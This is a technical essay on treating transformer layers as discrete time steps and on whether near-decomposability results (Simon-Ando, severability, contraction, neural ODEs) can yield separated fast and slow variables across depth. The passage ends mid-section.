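# Residual network depth as discretized time in transformers, and whether it can supply separated time scales

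## Residual networks, transformers and the layer index

A deep neural network turns an input into an output in stages, or layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), computes with it and passes a new vector to the next layer. In a residual network the new vector does not replace the old one. The layer computes a change and adds it to what came in:

x_(l+1) = x_l + f_l(x_l)

Here x_l is the vector that enters layer l, and f_l is a function with weights specific to that layer. A layer of this form is a residual block, and f_l(x_l) is its update. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the design for image recognition in 2015. In the simplest case, f_l is a small two-layer network, and *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) starts from this case.

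The equation resembles a step-by-step description of motion, in which each step computes a change from the present state and adds it to that state. Since about 2017, a number of mathematicians and machine-learning researchers have therefore treated the layer number as time. This is attractive because there are many theorems about processes in time, and some of them let researchers describe a huge system with very few variables. Whether those theorems apply to a language model depends on the details of how layers correspond to time, beginning with what happens in one time step.

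### One layer of a transformer

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector of d numbers. A text of n tokens becomes a table of n vectors, and every layer returns a table of the same shape. A token's residual stream is the sequence of vectors at its position from layer to layer.

A layer first normalises a copy of each token's vector by subtracting the mean of the entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. The normalised copies go into attention, the only part of the layer in which tokens affect one another. Attention computes a "query", a "key" and a "value" vector for each token. It compares each token's query with the keys, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values.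 In a model that writes text, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel, and the layer adds their combined output to the residual stream.

Then it normalises a fresh copy and feeds it to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that widens the vector, typically three or four times, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and shrinks the vector back to d numbers. The MLP treats every token separately. Its output is the second addition to the stream. Scardapane (2024), in *Alice's Adventures in a differentiable wonderland*, sums up the division of labour neatly: attention mixes the tokens, and the MLP mixes the channels, meaning the entries within one token's vector. In symbols, the whole layer is

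x_(l+1/2) = x_l + attention_l(norm(x_l))

x_(l+1) = x_(l+1/2) + MLP_l(norm(x_(l+1/2)))

After the last layer, the model normalises the final token's vector once more and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to predict the next token.

The placement of the normalisation affects whether the stream can keep growing with depth. The original transformer normalised after each addition, so it rescaled the stream itself at every step. Most later models normalise only the copy that each layer reads, so the final vector is a plain sum of the starting vector and all the updates, and nothing returns the stream to a standard length. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, prove an upper bound on the average size of the final entries that grows exponentially with the number of layers,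 even when training penalises large weights. If the layer also normalises each update before adding it, as Google's Gemma 3 does, the bound grows only linearly. These bounds describe worst cases, but *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measures real growth of the stream with depth. A vector that keeps getting longer is not settling in the ordinary sense, but its direction may still settle, and direction is roughly what remains after the next layer's normalisation.

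Some recent models no longer use the plain addition. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, describes four parallel residual streams per token, which each layer mixes with a learned matrix before adding its output. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online catalogue of model designs, also lists four streams for Tencent's Hy4. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) writes x_l as a matrix with one row per stream instead of a vector. Each layer still maps one state to the next, so the layer index can still be read as discrete time, but x_l is no longer carried over unchanged. In Motif 3, each row and column of the mixing matrix sums to one, so mixing alone doesn't change the sum of the four streams.

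### Depth as time, and what counts as the state

Kan and colleagues explicitly treat the layer index as a "discrete (artificial) time" and the table of token vectors as the state at that time. The embedded text is the initial condition, the updates act as the velocity, and the last layer is the terminal time. They count each transformer layer as two consecutive intervals, one for attention and one for the MLP. A model with 61 layers therefore makes 122 additions, and a "step" can mean either a whole layer or a single addition.

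The state of a system has to contain everything the rule needs to produce the next state. One token's residual stream does not, because, as *Intrinsic Structure* points out, the attention update at one position depends on the streams at other positions, which have their own trajectories. One can treat those contributions as an outside input, as that paper does, or treat the vectors of all n tokens as a single state. With 8,192 numbers per token, a thousand-token prompt gives a state of about eight million numbers, which is why there is interest in describing the motion with fewer.

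### Modes, eigenvalues and Jacobians in a two-number example

Two numbers are enough to show how such a reduction works. Let the state be p and q, and let the update move each about a quarter of the way toward the other while both leak away slowly:

p_new = p + 0.24(q − p) − 0.02p

q_new = q + 0.24(p − q) − 0.02q

From p = 10 and q = 2, one step gives 7.88 and 3.88. The sum goes from 12 to 11.76, a factor of 0.98, and the difference goes from 8 to 4, a factor of 0.5. The same factors apply at every later step and from every other starting point. The sum and the difference correspond to the modes of this rule, which are directions of the state that the rule only stretches or shrinks. Their factors are the eigenvalues. A mode dies out if the absolute value of its eigenvalue is below one and grows if it is above one.

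After five steps the difference is down to 0.25, while the sum is still about 10.85. From here on, half the sum approximates each number to within 0.13. One aggregate variable can replace two because the fast mode has died out while the slow one has hardly changed. A gap of this kind between fast and slow modes is called a time-scale separation.

Transformer layers are not linear, so a layer has no single set of modes. At any particular state, it has a layer Jacobian, the matrix that gives the response of each output number to a small change in each input number. In the example, raising p by 0.1 raises the next p by 0.074 and the next q by 0.024, so the rows of the Jacobian are (0.74, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.74). The Jacobian of a residual block equals the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of the update, so if the update responds only weakly to its input, every eigenvalue lies near one. This slowness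 comes from the residual addition and is not, on its own, evidence that training has produced a slow variable.

The Jacobian also depends on the state, so the same update rule can have a wide gap between its eigenvalues at one state and almost none at another. In the example, the pull 0.24(q − p) can be replaced by 0.24 tanh(q − p), and the opposite pull likewise, where tanh is a function that levels off at plus or minus one. When p and q are nearly equal, the eigenvalues are still about 0.98 and 0.5. At p = 10 and q = 2, the pull has levelled off, so small changes in q − p barely affect it and both eigenvalues are about 0.98.

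Some researchers estimate modes from recorded activity rather than derivatives. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) fits a linear operator to a model's layer-to-layer steps on texts about a given topic, and takes the operator's dominant modes as the main directions of change. These modes belong to the fitted operator, which need not match the Jacobian of any layer.

### Where this clock departs from ordinary time

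A system is autonomous if it follows the same rule at every step. The two-number example is autonomous, and so is a pendulum, which obeys the same law on every swing. An ordinary transformer is non-autonomous because each layer has its own weights. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) and *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Benedek and Török, 2026) both classify it this way for that reason.

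Suppose a second layer does the reverse of the one above, halving the sum and multiplying the difference by 0.98. Each layer alone has a wide gap between a fast and a slow mode, but run one after the other, they multiply both the sum and the difference by 0.49, which leaves no gap. A fast and a slow direction at every layer are therefore not enough; the directions must also stay the same, or at least turn slowly, from one layer to the next.

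Raschka lists several models from 2026 that are exceptions to the changing rule, because they run some of their layers more than once with the same weights. GLM-5.4 from the Chinese company Z.ai runs layers 27 to 54 twice, which makes 106 layer applications from 78 distinct layers. The two passes still differ, because each has its own gate on the size of the update, and attention on the second pass covers a different selection of tokens.

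The sequence of layers is also short. Farid puts the usual range at 6 to about 100 layers, and Raschka's entries for large recent models fall inside it, with 61 layers for DeepSeek V4, 78 for Hy4 and 93 for Kimi K3. Much of the classical theory concerns what a system does as time goes to infinity, and Farid accepts that notions such as attractors, the sets of states that nearby trajectories approach in the long run, need finite-time versions here. A mode multiplied by 0.98 at each layer would keep 29 per cent of its size over 61 layers and 15 per cent over 93, while a mode multiplied by 0.5 would be practically gone after ten. That leaves room for one gap of this width between time scales, but not obviously for a hierarchy of them.

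Finally, a physicist can wait for a system to come to rest, but a transformer stops at a layer that its designers chose in advance, whether or not its state has settled. Kimi K3, for example, stops at layer 93. The training objective doesn't require the state to settle either. In the formulation that Kan and colleagues analyse, the loss depends only on the final state and the correct answer, so the path to that state doesn't otherwise affect it. They show that, with the common placement of normalisation and no penalty on large weights, this training problem has solutions with arbitrarily large updates. The trajectory may then wind about widely, or it may reach its target almost at once and stay there. This result concerns an idealised training problem, but it means that we cannot assume a well-trained network comes to rest before its last layer, so settling has to be measured.

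### Two other clocks

"Time" in a language model can also mean two other things, and claims about one kind are easily confused with claims about another. Farid defines three clocks, each with its own state and rule.

| Clock | State | One tick |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | The residual streams of all tokens | A layer adds its update; weights and input text stay fixed |
| Training | All the weights of the model | The optimiser changes the weights to reduce the loss on a batch of text |
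| Generation | The text so far | The model draws one new token and appends it; the weights stay fixed |

In Farid's notation, a training step is θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η_t P_t ∇L(θ_t), where θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss on the current batch, η for the learning rate, and P for a matrix that rescales the gradient (the identity in plain gradient descent). A generation step divides the model's output scores by a temperature, converts them to probabilities and samples one token. Unlike a run through the layers, generation involves chance, and its state gets longer with each step.

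The clocks are nested, because writing one token takes a complete run through the layers, and each training step slightly changes the rule that all later runs follow. They also run at very different rates. Farid describes the weights as a slow variable, and depth and generation as fast processes that run while the weights stay fixed. This separates the time scales of different clocks, but it gives no reason to expect fast and slow motion within a single pass through the layers. Farid also notes that in simplified models of regression from examples in the prompt, one attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent, so a stack of layers can behave like a short training run.

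Depth can also be confused with generation. Jaca and colleagues distinguish the two by laying out tokens from left to right and layers from bottom to top. A "vertical" trajectory follows one token up through the layers, while a "horizontal" one stays at a fixed layer and follows the newest token as the text grows. Loops and slow drift in generated text are horizontal, so a transformer could show both without having a slow mode in the vertical direction.

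This section concerns the vertical direction, from layer to layer. In 1961 the economists Herbert Simon and Albert Ando worked out when a few variables can stand in for the many in a large system. They studied nearly decomposable systems, whose parts form groups that influence one another only weakly, so each group settles internally long before the groups have much effect on each other. Their argument requires time for this settling. Can a few dozen layers, each with its own rule, provide enough time for the fast motion to die out, so that a few variables can stand in for many?

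## What aggregation arguments need from time

In the two-number example, one sum stood for two numbers. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Simon and Ando, 1961) treats the case of many groups of variables, each with its own sum. Take a state x and a matrix P that acts on it at every step, x(t+1) = x(t)P. If the groups don't interact and we list the variables group by group, the non-zero entries of P all lie in square blocks along the diagonal, one block per group. Replacing the zeros outside the blocks with small numbers gives a nearly decomposable matrix. Simon and Ando showed that the system's motion is then a superposition of the motion of the separate groups, which governs the short run, and the motion of an aggregate system with one variable per group, which governs the long run.

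Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrates this with a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. In his example matrix, the heat-flow coefficient is 100 between neighbouring cubicles in the same room and 1 or 2 between cubicles on either side of a room wall. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough, though the rooms may still differ a good deal. Several days later, the whole building is almost uniform.

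Simon concludes from the theory that each group behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. He accepts that nearly decomposable matrices are a vanishingly small share of all possible matrices, but he holds that they are common in nature and that systems in which everything depends about equally on everything else are rare. Consumption was an awkward case from his own field. Most industries in an economy have strong links to only a few others, but consumption has strong links to nearly all of them, so he had to treat it separately.

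### A chain of four states

A small Markov chain shows the numbers involved. Imagine a large crowd of walkers spread over four states, which form two groups, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Inside a group, a walker stays put with probability 0.7 and switches to the other state with probability 0.3. Scale both by 0.99, and spread the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other group:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
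|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.297 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.297 | 0.693 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.693 | 0.297 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.297 | 0.693 |

The total number of walkers never changes, which accounts for one mode, with eigenvalue 1. The difference between states 1 and 2 shrinks at each step by a factor of 0.693 − 0.297 = 0.396, and so does the difference between states 3 and 4. The difference between the two group totals shrinks by 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If all the walkers start in state 1, the crowd spreads like this:

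| Steps | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.297 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.569 | 0.412 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.481 | 0.471 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 32 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 200 | 0.254 | 0.254 | 0.246 | 0.246 |

After five steps, about 1 per cent of the difference inside the group remains, compared with 90 per cent of the difference between the groups. From then on, each state holds almost exactly half its group's total, so the two group totals describe the chain as well as the four separate values do. The totals stay informative for a long time, with 52 per cent of the difference between the groups remaining after 32 steps.

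*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) shows the same process in successive powers of the matrix. After a rather short initial run, the rows within each diagonal block become practically identical, and only later do the blocks in the same column become multiples of one another. Row i of the t-th power gives the distribution over states t steps after starting in state i, so identical rows mean that the starting state inside the group no longer matters. In the chain, the first two rows of the fifth power are already close, with the first beginning 0.481, 0.471 and the second 0.471, 0.481.

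### What the theorem promises, and in what order

Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, give a careful modern statement of the result. Fix the blocks of a completely decoupled chain, and fix an error ε that you are willing to tolerate. Then there are a coupling limit δ and a time T, both of which depend on the blocks and on ε, such that for every matrix P within δ of the decoupled one:

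- up to time T, treating the groups as isolated gives the state to within ε;
- at all times, a small matrix with one row and column per group predicts the group totals to within ε;
- after time T, multiplying each group's total by fixed internal proportions recovers every single variable to within ε.

The theorem supplies a small enough coupling only after the blocks and the tolerance are fixed, so it gives no universal threshold below which coupling counts as weak.

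In the chain we can find T by hand. Start with all walkers in state 1, the hardest case. After t steps, a share 0.5(1 − 0.98^t) of them has leaked into the other group, which we ignore when we treat the first group as isolated. Meanwhile, each state in the first group is off its half share by 0.5 × 0.396^t. If we accept errors up to 0.05, the leak is small enough through step 5 and the imbalance is small enough from step 3, so T can be 3, 4 or 5. If the limit is 0.01, the imbalance is small enough only from step 5, but the leak is already too large at step 2, so no T works. To get one, we would have to cut the coupling from 0.01 to about 0.002.

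The approximation also depends on the blocks. If the coupling stays at 0.01 but walkers switch inside a group with probability 0.003 instead of 0.3, the internal modes are multiplied by 0.984 at each step. They then decay more slowly than the mode between groups, which is multiplied by 0.98. By the time a group has evened out internally, the groups have evened out with each other, so there is no period in which two totals can replace the four numbers. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) makes this dependence precise. The accuracy of the approximation depends on the largest coupling between groups, on the conditioning of the blocks (roughly, how sensitive their modes are to small changes) and on their indecomposability, meaning how far each group is from splitting into smaller ones.

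Aggregation also requires time scales to be separated across groups. *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, by Iwasaki and Bhandari, extends the procedure beyond Markov chains and states explicitly that the slowest mode of every group must be slower than all the other modes of *any* group. Fast settling in one group therefore doesn't make up for slow settling in another. In their made-up example, four species form two pairs, and time is continuous, so each mode has a decay rate instead of a factor per step. The slow modes of the two pairs decay at rates of about 0.57 and 2.6, and the fast ones at about 49.5 and 47.4, which leaves a wide gap between 2.6 and 47.4. Once the first pair has settled, one species makes up 32 per cent of its total and the other 68 per cent. The procedure uses these shares to replace the four equations with two.

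They also allow more than one aggregate variable per group, so a group with two or three slow modes gets two or three variables. The time-scale gap then has to lie between the modes one keeps and the modes one drops.

### Decomposable and aggregable periods

*Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, by Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, distinguishes two simplifications that hold at different times. A system is decomposable while one can follow each group and ignore the others. It is aggregable when one variable per group is enough to predict how those variables will change. At first, a nearly decomposable system is decomposable but not aggregable, because the variables within each group are still settling relative to one another. It is then both for a period. Once the flow between groups has had a noticeable cumulative effect, the system is no longer decomposable but remains aggregable.

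The four-state chain does not fully show this, because both states in a group leak at the same rate. The first group's next total is therefore always 0.99 times its current total plus 0.01 times the other group's, however the walkers are distributed within each group. The totals are aggregable from the first step, and only recovering the individual states requires waiting.

In a leakier version, walkers leave their group only from states 2 and 4, with probability 0.02 per step. A group's total by itself then doesn't determine its next total. If the first group's walkers are all in state 1, none leave at the next step, but if they are all in state 2, 2 per cent leave. After a few steps the walkers are spread almost evenly over the two states, and the group loses about 1 per cent per step wherever they started. In general, the exit rates in the aggregate matrix are averages over each group's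 states, weighted by the group's settled proportions, which are the wrong weights until the group has settled.

Shpak and colleagues asked whether evolving populations behave this way, with each group of genotypes settling around a local fitness peak long before the population drifts between peaks. They often do under point mutation if mutation is rare enough, though in some cases only trivially. Recombination makes the condition hard to satisfy because it mixes genotypes from different groups.

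### What it means to set an aggregate

Aggregates are most useful if we can reason about changing them, but the effect of changing an aggregate can depend on how its components change. Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this with total cholesterol in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Suppose that LDL cholesterol promotes heart disease, HDL cholesterol prevents it, and each can be high or low. Total cholesterol is "medium" if exactly one of the two is high. In their example, the probability of heart disease is 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, and 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no definite effect, and Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity, because it would produce one number that depended on how the drug in that trial shifted the two components.

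The ambiguity can be harmless, depending on the outcome. In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 0.3 probability of heart disease, so the total has a determinate effect on heart disease even though it could be reached either way. But HDL alone causes another disease in the model, and the effect of total cholesterol on that disease is still indeterminate.

A fast process inside the group can produce a similar situation without any such coincidence. Suppose an experimenter puts 90 per cent of the walkers in the first group of the original chain. Those walkers could all be in state 1, all in state 2, or split between the two. The difference between the two extreme choices is multiplied by 0.396 at each step, so it falls to 1 per cent of its original size after five steps and about 0.01 per cent after ten. After that, an observer can ignore how the experimenter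 split the walkers. Waiting would not help in the cholesterol example, because no process in it turns HDL into LDL or back.

In the leakier version, the choice of starting state still has a small effect, because walkers who start in state 2 tend to leave the first group sooner. After five steps, the second group holds about 3.1 percentage points more of the walkers if they all start in state 2 of the first group than if they all start in state 1. This difference is in the slow mode, so it shrinks by only about 2 per cent per step. Its size is roughly the coupling multiplied by the time the group takes to settle, here 0.02/(1 − 0.4), or 0.033. Fast settling and weak coupling therefore make the ambiguity small, and how small it has to be depends on the purpose.

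The experimenter also has to stop intervening. If someone moves the group's walkers back to state 1 at every step, none ever leave, whereas 2 per cent leave at each step if they are moved to state 2 instead. This difference persists however long the experimenter waits. Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, discusses a related distinction for systems at equilibrium. Some of these systems have two incompatible causal models, one for when we hold a certain variable fixed and one for when we let it vary. The second model fails to predict what happens when we intervene on that variable. Weinberger argues that this failure is no reason to prefer the first model, against an earlier argument by Dash that causal models inferred from equilibrium data are unreliable.

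The correct causal model can also depend on how long one waits. Yumi Iwasaki and Simon worked this out in a 1994 paper on causality and model abstraction. Weinberger's *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* explains the idea using their example of a bathtub, where water runs in from a tap and out through a drain. In the short run, more inflow raises the depth, which raises the pressure at the bottom, which drives more water out. In the long run, outflow equals inflow, so the tap alone fixes the outflow, which determines the pressure, which determines the depth. Pouring a bucket of water into the tub speeds up the outflow for a while but has no lasting effect.

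Iwasaki and Simon define two operations for turning one description into another. Equilibration sets a variable's rate of change to zero, on the assumption that it has had time to settle. Exogenization treats a variable as an outside input, on the assumption that the rest of the system hardly affects it over a short enough period. A farmer may treat rainfall as given when planning the next few harvests, although farming affects the climate over a century. The short-run bathtub model mixes dynamic and equilibrium equations, since depth changes over time while pressure adjusts at once. *Causal Ordering in a Mixed Structure* (Iwasaki, 1988) had already extended the theory of causal ordering to such mixtures and discussed how they approximate a model in which every variable takes time to change.

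In 2017, Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a strict test of a summary, called an exact transformation. For every permitted intervention, intervening on the detailed system and then summarising the result must give the same distribution of outcomes as summarising first and making the corresponding intervention in the smaller model. The group totals of the original chain pass. Those of the leakier chain fail by up to about three percentage points, unless we permit only interventions that place the walkers in the group's settled proportions. That restriction is close to a problem Beckers and Halpern raise in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019), that the right choice of probability distribution can hide real differences between the detailed model and its summary. They define stricter notions that rule this out and consider all potential interventions. A nearly decomposable system will generally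 fail those stricter tests just after an intervention and come close to passing them later.

### Nonlinear rules

Everything so far concerns linear rules. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, found early on that similar results hold for the long-run behaviour of one kind of nonlinear system, a model of prices. A much more general version came from Bousquet and Slotine (2015), in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*. They replace eigenvalues with contraction: a system is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially, so it forgets where it started. If each group is contracting by itself, and the aggregate system is too, then the whole behaves approximately as the sum of its parts, provided the coupling ε stays below a critical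 value. In the simplest case the condition is

(ε/β_f) × (a + bc/β_g) < 1

Here β_f is the rate at which the effect of the groups' starting points decays, and β_g is the corresponding rate for the aggregate system. The other three numbers bound the disturbances that coupling causes: a bounds the effect of the groups' internal displacements on the groups themselves, b the effect of the aggregate state on the groups, and c the effect of internal displacements on the aggregate. The faster the groups settle internally, the more coupling the system can tolerate.

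Bousquet and Slotine test this on a building with two floors and two rooms on each. An air conditioner between the floors has its thermostats swapped, so it drives two of the rooms further apart in temperature. For their choice of heat-flow functions, the critical coupling is about 0.20. In simulations at half that value, the temperatures on each floor even out quickly, and the difference between the floors then follows the aggregate equation. At 2.5 times the critical value, the building has several equilibria that the aggregate equation does not predict, and at five times the value it is often unstable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system slightly above the critical value may still follow its aggregate equation. But the example shows that when coupling is strong, the aggregate equation can predict the wrong kind of behavior, not just inaccurate values.

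Two details of their result matter for systems whose rule changes. First, the rule may depend on an outside input, as long as the input changes on the slow time scale. Each group's settled state then drifts, and the group follows it. Second, they read Simon's phrase about dependence "in only an aggregate way" more loosely than he did. In general, a group affects the rest through the values at which its variables settle, which need not reduce to a sum or an average.

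### Testing one group at a time

Simon and Ando's theorem applies to the whole system at once. All the groups have to settle before any of the slow motion matters, and every variable has to belong to exactly one group. Yu and colleagues see little reason why a large, uneven network should happen to satisfy this, so they developed a measure for a single set of states C, which they call severability. It combines two quantities. Retention, ρ, is the probability that a walker who starts at random in C has not left it by time t. Mixing, μ, indicates how far the walkers who have stayed have forgotten where in C they began. If Q is the block of P for the k states in C, then

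ρ(C, t) = (1/k) × (the sum of all entries of Q^t)

μ(C, t) = 1 − (1/k) × Σ_i d(q_i, q̄)

σ(C, t) = (ρ + μ)/2

where q_i is row i of Q^t, rescaled to sum to one, q̄ is the average of these rows, and d is half the sum of the absolute differences between two rows. The severability σ is at most 1.

For the group {1, 2} in the original chain, retention is 0.99^t and mixing is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4^t. Severability starts at 0.75, peaks at 0.974 at step 4, and falls to 0.86 by step 32. The badly chosen set {1, 3} scores 0.38 at step 4, because its walkers leave quickly and those who stay rarely cross from one state to the other. The peak is the best time to switch from one description of the group to the other. Yu and colleagues prove that one can neglect the group's influence on its surroundings up to any chosen time T, and that a single number with one decay factor reproduces that influence over all times.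 In both cases the error is at most a constant times 1 − σ(T), where the constant depends on the number of states in the group but not on T or the matrix entries. Recovering Simon and Ando's global result requires a common time at which every group has high severability.

They tested the idea on a standard model of an electricity grid made of three linked copies of a smaller grid. At step 64, the three copies have severabilities of 0.753, 0.753 and 0.807, while an arbitrary division into two parts gives 0.611 and 0.646. They then ran the full nonlinear equations with one part collapsed to a single variable. The reduced model followed the original much better when that part was one of the three copies than when it came from the arbitrary division. Groups may also overlap, and some states may belong to none, so failing to find a useful aggregate in one part of a network doesn't rule out finding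 one elsewhere. In a random network with groups nested inside larger groups, the best-scoring set grew from a single node to 16 nodes, then 64, then all 256, as the walkers had more time, so each further level of the hierarchy takes up a later stretch of time.

### Five conditions

These results yield five conditions for replacing each group of variables with one number. The fourth, that the groups stay the same over time, holds automatically in an autonomous system, but a transformer could in principle regroup its variables at every layer.

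1. **Weak coupling.** The influence between groups is small enough for the particular groups and for the error one will accept. In the chain, a coupling of 0.01 is weak enough for an error of 0.05 and too strong for an error of 0.01.
2. **Fast settling inside groups.** Each group quickly loses track of how its total was divided among its members and reaches stable internal proportions, or, in a nonlinear system, a stable internal state.
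3. **A gap between fast and slow rates.** The slowest internal mode that one discards, in any group, dies out well before the modes that one keeps. The chain has 0.396 against 0.98.
4. **Groups that persist from step to step.** The same variables stay together, and their settled proportions change slowly if at all.
5. **Enough steps between the two scales.** The process runs long enough for the internal differences to fade, and the slow differences are still there when one reads the result. In the chain this window opens after three to five steps, and half of the slow mode is left after about 34.

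## Layers as steps of a differential equation

Much of the theory of fast and slow variables, including Bousquet and Slotine's result for nonlinear systems, concerns differential equations. To apply it to a residual network, we need an equation whose solution the network follows. The usual derivation puts a step size h in front of the update:

x_(l+1) = x_l + h f(x_l, θ_l)

where θ_l stands for the weights of layer l. Subtracting x_l and dividing by h gives

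(x_(l+1) − x_l)/h = f(x_l, θ_l)

The left side is now a change of state per unit of time. If h shrinks while the number of layers grows, so that the total time stays the same, it becomes a derivative:

dx/dt = f(x(t), θ(t))

The residual update is forward Euler, the simplest numerical method for solving this equation. Forward Euler computes the velocity at the current state, moves at that velocity for a time h, and repeats. For dx/dt = −x, starting from x = 1, the exact solution at t = 1 is 0.368. One Euler step gives 0, ten steps of 0.1 give 0.349, and a hundred steps of 0.01 give 0.366. An ordinary residual network has no h in its formula, which amounts to h = 1.

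Several mathematicians adopted this view in 2017. In *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, Weinan E (2017) suggested designing learning systems as continuous dynamical systems. The weights then act as a control that moves every input to a point from which a simple linear fit can predict the answer. E also noted that solving the equation accurately is not the main concern, since the equation is only a way to represent data. Training therefore does not particularly favor networks that solve the equation accurately.

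*Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (Haber and Ruthotto, 2017) uses the equation to work out when small changes in the input stay small. It requires that no eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian of f has a positive real part, that the weights change slowly with depth, and that h is small enough to keep |1 + hλ| at or below 1. The paper's examples are three ten-layer networks that act on two numbers, with h = 0.1 and the same weights in every layer. Eigenvalues of 2 multiply a small disturbance by 1.2 per layer, so nearby inputs move apart. Eigenvalues of −2 multiply it by 0.8, so all inputs shrink towards zero. With eigenvalues of i and −i, the inputs circle the origin and the distances between them stay roughly the same.

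Haber and Ruthotto count the second network as a failure too, because later layers cannot tell apart inputs that have merged, and the training gradients vanish. Yet aggregation relies on this decay. Chang, Meng and colleagues avoided it in *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2017) by designing three networks whose equations have purely imaginary eigenvalues, so no component decays. They also added a training penalty on differences between the weights of successive layers. One of these networks, with 1,202 layers, classified 93.84 per cent of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. An ordinary residual network of the same depth, with twice as many parameters, classified 92.07 per cent correctly. So a network can follow a differential equation and work well without fast modes to discard.

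### Neural ODEs and transformers

*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) replaced the stack of layers with a neural ODE, in which one network computes the velocity at any state and time, and a standard numerical solver finds the final state. The solver chooses its steps based on its error, so the model has no fixed depth. The nearest equivalent is the number of times the solver evaluates the velocity, which rose during training.

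Chen and colleagues also changed how the model computes gradients. Ordinary training stores the state at every layer, because the gradient for a layer's weights depends on the state there. They instead solve a second equation backwards in time. If a(t) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the state at time t, then

da/dt = −a(t)ᵀ ∂f/∂x

The solver follows the adjoint a from the final time back to the start, recomputing x(t) by running the original equation in reverse. This adjoint method needs the same amount of memory however many steps the solver takes. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the neural ODE had an error of 0.42 per cent with 0.22 million parameters, against 0.41 per cent for a residual network with 0.60 million. The current version of the paper corrects one of its better-known results, the number of velocity evaluations in the backward pass, from about half the number in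 the forward pass to about 0.8 times. In 2026, Vanni and colleagues traced the mistake to a logging bug.

Neural ODEs did less well on harder images. *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (Queiruga, Erichson and colleagues, 2020) lists average accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 67.94 per cent for a neural ODE and 93.84 per cent for a residual network, though the residual network has seven times as many parameters. In *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) knew of no neural ODE more accurate than ResNet-18, a small residual network, on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. One handicap is that solutions of a well-behaved differential equation never cross. A single residual block with f(x) = −2x turns x into −x, so it swaps 1 and −1. A well-behaved equation cannot do this in one dimension, because the two trajectories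 would have to meet. Sander and colleagues trained a 300-layer residual network to compute −x²/2, and its trajectories crossed.

*Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2019) extends this reading to transformers. It treats tokens as interacting particles whose velocity has two parts, one from attention and one from the MLP. A transformer layer applies attention first and then the MLP, a scheme called Lie–Trotter splitting, whose error per step is proportional to the square of the step size. A symmetric arrangement, with half an MLP step before attention and half after it, reduces the error to the order of the step size cubed. Lu and colleagues built this "Macaron" layer, and translation scores rose in three comparisons, from 34.4 to 35.4, from 27.3 to 28.9, and from 28.4 to 30.2. Numerical analysis evidently suggested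 a better layer, though the gain could have causes other than solving an equation more accurately.

*Flowing Through Layers* (Fein-Ashley, 2025) proves that a transformer's token states converge to the solution of a differential equation as the number of layers grows. The velocity must satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much it can differ between nearby states. If the velocity also pulls nearby states together, the system is contracting, as Bousquet and Slotine's result requires. But the theorem applies to a sequence of ever deeper networks that approximate a given equation, whereas training produces a single network with, say, 61 layers and no equation specified in advance.

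### How closely a network follows its equation

One can find a differential equation for any finite list of layers by placing them at equal intervals along a time axis and filling the gaps by any convenient rule. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026), for example, holds each layer's weights constant until the next layer begins. We therefore learn little about a network from the differential-equation reading unless the network stays close to the solution of a well-behaved equation.

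Sander and colleagues worked out how close it stays. They study a network of N layers with an explicit step size of 1/N:

x_(l+1) = x_l + (1/N) f(x_l, θ_l)

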